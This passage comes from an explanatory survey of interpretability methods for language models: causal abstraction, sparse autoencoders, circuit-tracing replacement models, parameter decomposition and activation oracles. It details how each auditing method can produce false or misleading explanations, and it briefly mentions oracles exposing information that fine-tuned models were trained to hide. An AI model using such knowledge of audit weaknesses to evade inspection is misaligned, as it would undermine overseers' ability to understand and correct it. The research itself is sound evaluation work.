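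Neither remedy establishes what kind of probe researchers should use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recount an objection to using only linear probes that Tiago Pimentel, one of their co-authors, raised with others in 2020. Neural networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no reason to assume in advance that they store information linearly, and a linear probe may miss a property stored in a curved pattern. One of Pimentel's proposals was to report the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity instead of fixing the complexity in advance. According to Sutter and colleagues, probing researchers never resolved the issue.

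### Swapping parts of an activation

Even a perfectly selective probe may find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as expected. Causal abstraction is a framework that builds on this test to decide whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect it to an older question in philosophy, about what it takes for a brain or any other physical system to carry out a computation. Early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the steps of the computation. Many philosophers came to think that such mappings were too easy to find. Causal abstraction is stricter, because the mapping must also hold when someone intervenes:

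translation of (network's run after a change) = algorithm's run after the translated change

Here is a small example, adapted from theirs. The task is to look at four binary digits and say yes if the left pair and the right pair both match or both differ. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the left pair matches, then checks the right pair, and says yes if the two results are the same. The network has four hidden units:

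h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

It outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together store whether the left pair matches, since both are 0 when it does and one is 1 when it doesn't.

An interchange intervention tests this. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then reruns the base, replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source, and lets the network finish.

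| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | matches | differs | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | differs | matches | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | differs | differs | yes |

The network outputs no for both original inputs but yes after the swap, as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and the outputs match for all of them. If the researcher had guessed that h₁ alone stored the result and swapped only that unit, the outputs would have matched for 168 pairs, or 66 percent. The test can therefore detect a wrong guess about where a network stores something.

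### Alignment maps

In large networks, a variable rarely has its own units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers of the same length. A few entries in the new list are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher swaps those entries, then applies the map in reverse to get back an activation that the network can use.

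Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger helped develop, finds the map by training:

1. Choose a base, a source and a variable in the proposed algorithm.
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if that variable had its value from the source.
3. Translate both activations, copy the chosen entries from the source to the base, translate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the map to make the algorithm's answer more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone.

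The original method used only rotations, which turn the space of activations without stretching or bending it. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation or even a linear map. The map is trained to make the network give the algorithm's answers, and a flexible enough map could do this by calculating those answers itself, much as a flexible probe can calculate a property itself.

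### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that if a network meets five conditions and alignment maps are unrestricted, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some map matches the network to it perfectly. The theorem covers interventions that use values the network could produce from actual inputs, which is how researchers usually run these tests.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
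|---|---|
| Someone could number all the possible inputs in a list, even an endless one | There are then always unused activations left over |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | An activation identifies its input |
| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | The map can produce any answer it needs |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer | The spare unit keeps information about the base input |
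| The network solves the task | Its answers are already right when nobody swaps anything |

Most of these conditions are mild for a language model. The first holds because texts can be numbered in a list. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet the second before training if rounding is ignored. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory but consider it realistic in practice.

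The proof constructs a map that works like an enormous lookup table. Suppose the base is input 7, the source is input 12, and the variable is the result for the left pair:

1. The map translates the activation for input 12 into a list in which every entry, taken by itself, identifies input 12. It does the same for input 7 and all the others.
2. After the swap, one entry identifies input 12 and the rest identify input 7. No input produces this mixed list naturally.
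3. The mixed list contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer, using the left pair from input 12 and the right pair from input 7.
4. Since no natural activation corresponds to the mixed list, the reverse map can send it anywhere. The proof sends it to an unused activation that makes the network give that answer.

The first step is possible because there are far more real numbers than items in any list. The last step works because a small change to an activation doesn't affect the network's answer, so each answer comes from infinitely many activations, and each mixed list can have its own activation.

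The network contributes almost nothing to the perfect match. The entry that is supposed to hold the result for the left pair instead identifies the entire input. The map does the algorithm's calculation and then gives the network an activation that leads to the right output, so matching another algorithm would require changing only the table.

Sutter and colleagues call their construction an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it or that a map trained on some inputs would work on others. They ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

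### Matches with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues first used the task from the worked example, with a list of four numbers in place of each digit. A small network with three layers of 16 units learned to solve it more than 99 percent of the time. They then compared rotations with nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks, whose steps can be undone exactly.

With rotations, the match with the two-comparison algorithm was much worse at the third layer than at the first, which seems to show where the network stores its comparisons. But this difference disappeared with a nonlinear map, because the match was then nearly perfect at every layer.

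They also tested untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy in the best of five runs, on a task where guessing gives about 50 percent. The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, so this result is separate evidence that a trained map can supply an algorithm the network lacks.

Nonlinear maps didn't always succeed. One proposed algorithm stores the first list of numbers and does all the comparing later. Its match with the trained network stayed near 50 percent for every kind of map. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99 percent on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it could not get above 55 percent even on the training data. Real maps have limited capacity, and this one was apparently too small to build the table that the theorem describes.

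A further experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task involves three comparisons, P, Q and R, and there are two ways to arrive at the answer:

- Work out "P and Q" and "Q and R", then say yes if either is true.
- Work out "P or R", then say yes if both that and Q are true.

The two methods always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to use the first method and another to use the second, by requiring each network's second layer to store the intermediate results of its assigned method. With rotations, the correct method matched perfectly at that layer in both networks, while the wrong method reached about 75 percent in the first network and 65 percent in the second. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished in the first network, and both methods matched perfectly in the second. An auditor using nonlinear maps could not have told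 which method either network used.

The last experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released copies saved during training. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other name.

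Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the untrained versions of all four matched the algorithm almost perfectly. The fully trained versions of the two small models matched it less well, perhaps because training had made the necessary information harder to reach.

The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but a map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every step tested, including before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their match improved roughly as the model's performance did.

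### New names and assumptions about storage

One reply is that a good map should work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Geiger and colleagues argue that it is best to explore which mappings to accept together with generalization and prediction. Sutter and colleagues found support for this. In their main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in the training sentences. When none of the test names had appeared in training, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. They could still match it to the trained model, perfectly with a nonlinear map and fairly well with a linear one.

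This is the best evidence that an auditor can detect a map that has memorized its answers, but the test inputs have to differ in the right way. New sentences with old names did not expose the memorization. In the task with three comparisons, the test inputs were also new, yet the nonlinear maps still matched each network to a method it had not been trained to use. A map that has learned a general rule, such as how to derive one set of comparisons from another, can pass tests on any number of new inputs.

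A second reply is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions, on the grounds that networks store information linearly. The experiment with the two methods supports this, since rotations identified the right one both times. But Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found exceptions, in which language models represented the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted nonlinear map can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

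They admit that the Pythia results make linear storage look plausible, because the linear maps' accuracy tracked the model's actual performance, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even these maps may have learned part of the task themselves. They advise using linear maps for variables that researchers have reason to think are stored linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

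Whichever map an auditor chooses, it makes sense to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the match is just as good there, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned. The same check is useful for sparse autoencoders. Verbalizers need a comparison with a model that sees only the input.

### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated parts of an activation, one that separates the inputs into groups and another that changes the output. The map uses the first to control the second, which makes it look as though the network does so too.

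A simplified version of their example has two numbers in the activation. The first, g, is −1 when the subject of a sentence is "man" and +1 when it is "woman", and no later part of the network uses it. The second, n, controls the verb: the network writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now suppose someone proposes the absurd rule that "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one, and tests it with this linear map:

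u = g and v = n − g

The reverse map sets g = u and n = u + v. The sentence about the man has u = −1 and v = 0, and the one about the woman has u = 1 and v = −2. Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's gives n = 1, so the network writes "are". Copying in the other direction gives n = −3, so the network writes "is". Both results match the rule's predictions, even though gender has no effect on the verb in this network. The swaps change the verb because the reverse map adds u to v to compute n.

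The researchers found the same false rule in Pythia-1b, a real language model, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two numbers. They also proved that linear maps can produce such matches whenever the two directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. A similar theorem with stricter conditions applies to rotations.

The rule about gender is easy to reject, because the unaltered model writes singular verbs after both subjects. A second case, in which Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, is more worrying. The model gets about 99 percent of the sums right, and a public benchmark had suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to succeed. When the researchers took the carry value from "18 and 11", which has no carry, and put it into "27 and 64", a successful swap changed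 the answer from 91 to 81.

They then removed the two directions the map had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random pairs of directions. If the model had depended on those two directions to carry the one, accuracy should have fallen much further. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't depend on them. In another test, a map used the same separation between sums with and without a carry to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

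An auditor can also look for false matches by moving an activation to many points on the plane the map found and recording the output at each. For a real variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each input's activation already lies in the region that produces its output. In the false matches, the activations separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. This check and the removal test give evidence of whether the network uses the variable when it runs normally, which accuracy on swaps cannot establish.

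Other work from 2026 builds restrictions into the method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations partly through linear maps that cannot stretch distances. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three safeguards against maps made complex enough to pass a test. Researchers can require each variable to have its own part of the system, penalize maps that leave out real causal effects, and change several variables at once to reveal interactions that single swaps miss. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

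## Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

A researcher has to name a property or an algorithm in advance to train a probe or an alignment map, but not to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognizable concept.

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent far more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, because only a few concepts matter for any one word. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations of 2,304 numbers. Each SAE's dictionary had 73,728 directions, of which between 80 and 320 were active for an average word, depending on the settings.

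An SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates a strength for every direction, and the decoder adds the directions up:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, and eⱼ · x is a weighted sum of its numbers. The encoder turns negative results into zeros, so it is nonlinear. The decoder is linear, multiplying each direction dⱼ by its strength zⱼ and adding the results to a constant c. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, although it is not an input like age or income.

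Training balances accuracy against brevity:

loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a popular alternative called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

Suppose an activation x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write x exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. No term in the loss depends on which description the target model uses.

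### What a short sum leaves unexplained

Once the strengths are known, the decoder's sum is as easy to follow as the bank's loan formula. The encoder is harder to understand because the formula for each feature's strength, though easy to write down, takes 2,304 unnamed numbers as inputs. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active also depends on how strongly all the others respond.

A feature also has two roles, because the encoder reads from the activation and the decoder writes to it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares the encoder and decoder sides of features with the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B. In early layers, many features recognized a particular group of input words, but almost none promoted a coherent group of output words. The pattern was reversed in late layers. A label based on the text that activates a feature can therefore correctly describe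 what the feature detects without indicating its effect on the output.

The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct can also matter. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explained 85 percent of the variation in the activations, leaving 15 percent undescribed. Even a small error can badly damage a model's performance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after a tenth of its training.

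The features also need names, and there are too many to name by hand. Researchers usually show a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and others that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. The resulting label comes from another black box, and it describes a correlation between the content of the texts and the feature's activation.

Liu and Deng looked for more direct evidence in the weights. They counted a feature as coherent if the ten words it promotes most were similar in spelling and meaning and if its influence was concentrated on a few words. About 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B met this standard. These shares depend on the cutoffs they chose, and the remaining features may have other functions, such as directing the model's attention. As predicted, removing a coherent feature changed the score of its top word more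 than removing a comparable incoherent feature did in at least 88 percent of pairs in every layer tested.

### Tests against random networks

Language models also grade the labels. In a common test, a model reads a feature's label and some text with certain words marked, then judges whether those words activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether features can get high grades even when the network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, then graded 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the grades for the random networks were similar to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Grades fell almost to chance in a control where the same word received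 different random numbers each time it appeared, which suggests that the test was not simply too easy.

The labels for the random networks may well be correct. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can name it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A high grade therefore shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but the feature may reflect the text rather than anything the model learned.

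Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 percent of the variation but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of the directions.

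The results were more uniform when some directions were much more common than others, as they probably are in language. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variation. TopK found 43 percent of the directions and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. In this test, the most common 9 percent of directions accounted for about 59 percent of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because a dangerous behavior may depend on a concept that rarely appears.

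Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had a crippled part. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). These are results for Gemma 2 2B:

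| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different SAE designs and settings, so only scores in the same row are comparable. In the concept test, guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance.

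The version whose directions stayed near their random starting points did remarkably well, but those directions could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also change this version's encoder freely, and the label test measures only when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30 percent of the labels scored above 0.7. The fully fixed versions were also clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts.

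These experiments are good evidence that the usual scores aren't enough to validate an SAE. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of the method.

SAEs have also done poorly in direct comparisons with simpler tools. Peng and colleagues review a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers that used SAE features did no better than ones that used the original activations. In another study, prompting a model to write about a given concept worked better than strengthening an SAE feature. Peng and colleagues point out that in both cases the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as the topics that make people click on a headline. This is a sensible use of a tool with doubtful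 labels, because researchers can check each suggestion on new data without trusting the SAE.

### Concepts that do not fit on a line

A single direction can represent how strongly a concept is present, but some concepts have more structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colors along curves and curved surfaces. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday toward the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

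Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, but it can describe every point on the circle with four directions:

| Day | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect, but the individual features are misleading. The north feature is strongest on Wednesday, so a language model given only its top examples might label it "Wednesday", even though it is nearly as strong on Tuesday. Adding 1 to the north feature on a Monday would move the activation off the circle rather than to Wednesday. It would land between Monday and Tuesday, but about 1.4 times as far from the center. The four directions would describe the circle just as well if they were all rotated by 20 degrees,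 so two training runs could learn different features, much as equally accurate additive models can have different curves.

With a larger dictionary, the SAE could instead learn one feature per day. The labels would be correct, but nothing in the dictionary would show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two solutions, with some features covering a narrow stretch of a curve and others overlapping across much of it. In their artificial tests, small groups of features captured whole shapes only when the number of active features was close to the right value. Outside that range, the researchers could still recover the shapes by grouping features that tended to appear together or to exclude one another. The reader then has to interpret groups of features instead of single ones.

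Researchers can also build the structure into the tool. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of activations into regions and give each region its own set of directions:

x ≈ center of the region + t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + … + t₁₀w₁₀

One region in Llama 3.1 8B covers movies, and its local directions separate genres. Another covers the word "National" in different contexts. An activation near a border can belong partly to several regions, each with a weight between 0 and 1.

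This usually gives a shorter account than an SAE. Shafran and colleagues report that, on average, 75 percent of the SAE features active on a word had no clear connection to its context. In most settings, moving activations toward a region's center also changed a model's writing more effectively than strengthening SAE features, and it often scored about twice as high for coherence and relevance.

However, the method's output is also hard to interpret. The largest version has 32,000 regions, each with a center and ten directions, for a total of 352,000 lists of numbers. Broad concepts such as emotions still extend over several neighboring regions. Within a region, any rotation of the ten directions fits the data equally well, so only the ten together have a definite meaning. Yet human and machine annotators rarely chose "no pattern" when asked about a single direction. They can evidently find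 patterns in arbitrary directions, which is another reason to treat labels with caution.

An autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder could store the day as a single angle θ and reconstruct the activation as (cos θ, sin θ). This is shorter and clearer than four strengths if the reader knows that the decoder maps angles to a circle. If the decoder is a neural network, the reader has to discover what shape it produces. The contributions of separate features may also no longer add together, so the effect of changing one feature can depend on the others. A sufficiently flexible decoder could even do the interesting calculation itself, as an unrestricted alignment map can.

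### Explaining a stand-in

An SAE describes an activation at one point in a network, but not how the network computed it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) try to describe that computation with a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates part of the original.

Each layer of a language model typically has an attention step, which moves information between words, followed by a block of neurons that processes each word separately. The replacement model keeps the attention steps but swaps the neurons for a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features from a large dictionary, but it predicts the neuron block's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder is computed from the activation at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

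A replacement model with 10 million features predicted the same next word as the original 18-layer model on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts where the original predicted the correct word with less than 80 percent confidence, so the replacement might match it more often on easier prompts.

That is too inaccurate for studying individual answers, so they make a correction for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls the uncorrected version a full replacement model and the corrected one a local replacement model. The local model adds back whatever the transcoder missed, and Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. As with Steerling's residual, this match is guaranteed, so it isn't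 evidence that the features are right.

Ameisen and colleagues use the local model to draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. The missing parts appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no explanation of their own. In one case, a model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

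Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain how they formed. When asked to choose the year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on where the model attended.

Even a graph without gaps explains the replacement model, and may not explain the original network. For example, a network for the four-digit task from the previous section could check whether each pair matches in one layer and compare the two results in the next. A cross-layer transcoder could learn 16 features at the first layer, one for each possible input, and each could write both the results of the checks and the final answer. It would reproduce both layers perfectly with only one feature active per input. But its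 graph would show the answer coming directly from the digits, without using the checks.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes to, so a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers counts as only twice as large as one that writes to a single layer. Using another feature at a later layer can easily add more to the penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small network with a known algorithm, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with parallel single steps. It also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where using single-layer transcoders sometimes led to a very different explanation of the same behavior than using cross-layer ones.

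The shortcuts also help make the graphs readable. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. They acknowledge that some of the missing steps may exist in the original model.

Researchers have to change the original network to find out whether it works as the graph suggests. In the four-digit network, an auditor could reverse the result of one check and run the rest of the network. The answer would change, although the transcoder's graph predicts it wouldn't.

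Ameisen and colleagues ran many experiments of this kind. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit from 6 and 9. When they reversed the features for the 6, the last-digit path weakened while the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the view that the paths are separate, although nothing in the graph explains why the last digit became 8.

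Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. The match was worse for exact effects across more layers. One layer after a change, the local replacement and the original model responded in fairly similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged more with each further layer. The researchers also usually changed groups of features together and chose the layers where the change had the most effect. Their experiments are therefore good evidence for the broad outline of a mechanism but not for every arrow in a graph.

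Addition was also a rare case where they could check their labels, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. After looking at ordinary text, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but the full set of sums showed that it responds specifically to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They expect labels for vaguer subjects, such as refusals, to be even less reliable.

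### Taking apart the model's own weights

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid building a stand-in. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each of the target model's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The last term, Δ, is the remainder, which training keeps small. The pieces and Δ add up to the original weights, so an auditor who removes a piece changes the target model itself.

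Meaningless pieces could easily add up to an exact sum, so the method also requires that unimportant pieces be removable. A separate neural network estimates how important each piece is for each word. Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces, fully or partly, should then barely change the model's predictions.

This test is demanding because it covers any combination of pieces. Suppose the method splits a weight of 5 into 5, 3 and −3. Removing both the 3 and the −3 changes nothing, but removing only the −3 leaves a weight of 8, so these two pieces don't qualify as unimportant. The test also rules out a decomposition with a separate piece for every training example. Each piece could give the right answer for its own example, but leaving the others switched on would ruin the prediction.

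There are far too many combinations of removals to try them all, so during training the program tries random ones. It also uses an adversary to search for the most damaging ones by adjusting the removals step by step to increase the error.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use after training and an average of 205 were active for each word. The next table shows the model's prediction loss with different pieces in place, leaving out Δ. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

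| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it could push the model's predictions from the original ones using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The score was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are very important, and a long enough search can find them. They want to lower these scores but don't think the ideal is zero, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter in normal use. They have no firm answer for how much robustness is enough.

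Other results for Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition were more encouraging. Enlarging the dictionary of an SAE or a transcoder often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of concepts found depends partly on the size researchers choose. Bushnaq and colleagues trained versions of their decomposition with between half and four times as many available pieces, but each used between 6,500 and 7,000 by the stricter count in this test. The method also works on attention, which the cross-layer transcoder leaves unexplained. One pair of pieces made several attention heads focus on the most recent words, and removing one of them greatly reduced that focus.

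In the first comparison with transcoders, the decomposition gave better predictions for the same number of active parts. This clear lead disappeared when all the methods were trained for the same goal, although the decomposition did better on tests it had not been trained for.

The pieces also let an auditor test an explanation by editing the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was important when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and changed its output so that the model would produce an "o". The edit worked but had more side effects than ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples, and they had picked a task where they expected the method to do well.

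The method still has a black-box part, the neural network that decides which pieces are important for each word. An auditor can test its decisions without understanding it, by removing the pieces it marks as unimportant and comparing the model's outputs. But the adversary's success shows that decisions can pass a few of these tests and fail the next one. The readable part is also far from a complete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly the pieces influence one another, but a person couldn't use them to calculate the output of even this small model.

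## Language models that describe activations

Probes, sparse autoencoders and replacement models all leave an auditor with something to interpret, such as a score, a list of features or a graph. A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words, so anyone who can read can use it. Most verbalizers are copies of the target model with extra training, which makes them about as complex as the target. Nobody can follow the calculation that leads from an activation to a sentence, so any trust in that sentence has to come from tests.

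### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. To use one of these oracles, an auditor would:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and save the activations for some of the words.
2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with one placeholder for each saved activation.
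3. Add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, in one of the oracle's early layers.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

Step 3 uses this formula, where h is the oracle's own activation, v is the saved one and |v| is the length of v:

new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives the saved activation the same length as the oracle's own.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some came from conversations in which the target was told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle had to answer questions about that behavior. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. For the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 words or word fragments that came just before or after the text the activations came from.

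In all these examples, the researchers could get the right answer from a text. They hoped the skill would carry over to information that no text contains, and the oracles revealed some information that fine-tuned models had been trained to hide. However, Karvonen and colleagues, who describe the approach as "black-box interpretability", warn that the oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty.

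An oracle can also base a false answer on the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by ten points. When asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) changed the training in four ways to address vague and invented answers. The resulting oracles were more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

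### Natural language autoencoders, step by step

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no questions. Its two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, take an activation into text and back:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one of the words.
2. It writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 words and word fragments in total.
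3. The reconstructor reads only this text. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, followed by a linear step that produces the reconstruction.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction.

The researchers report the results as variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − average squared distance to the reconstruction / average squared distance to the mean activation

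A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the mean activation would score 0.

Training can't start from plain copies of the target model, because a language model has never been trained on activations in place of words and outputs nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore first cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this warm start, the variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4.

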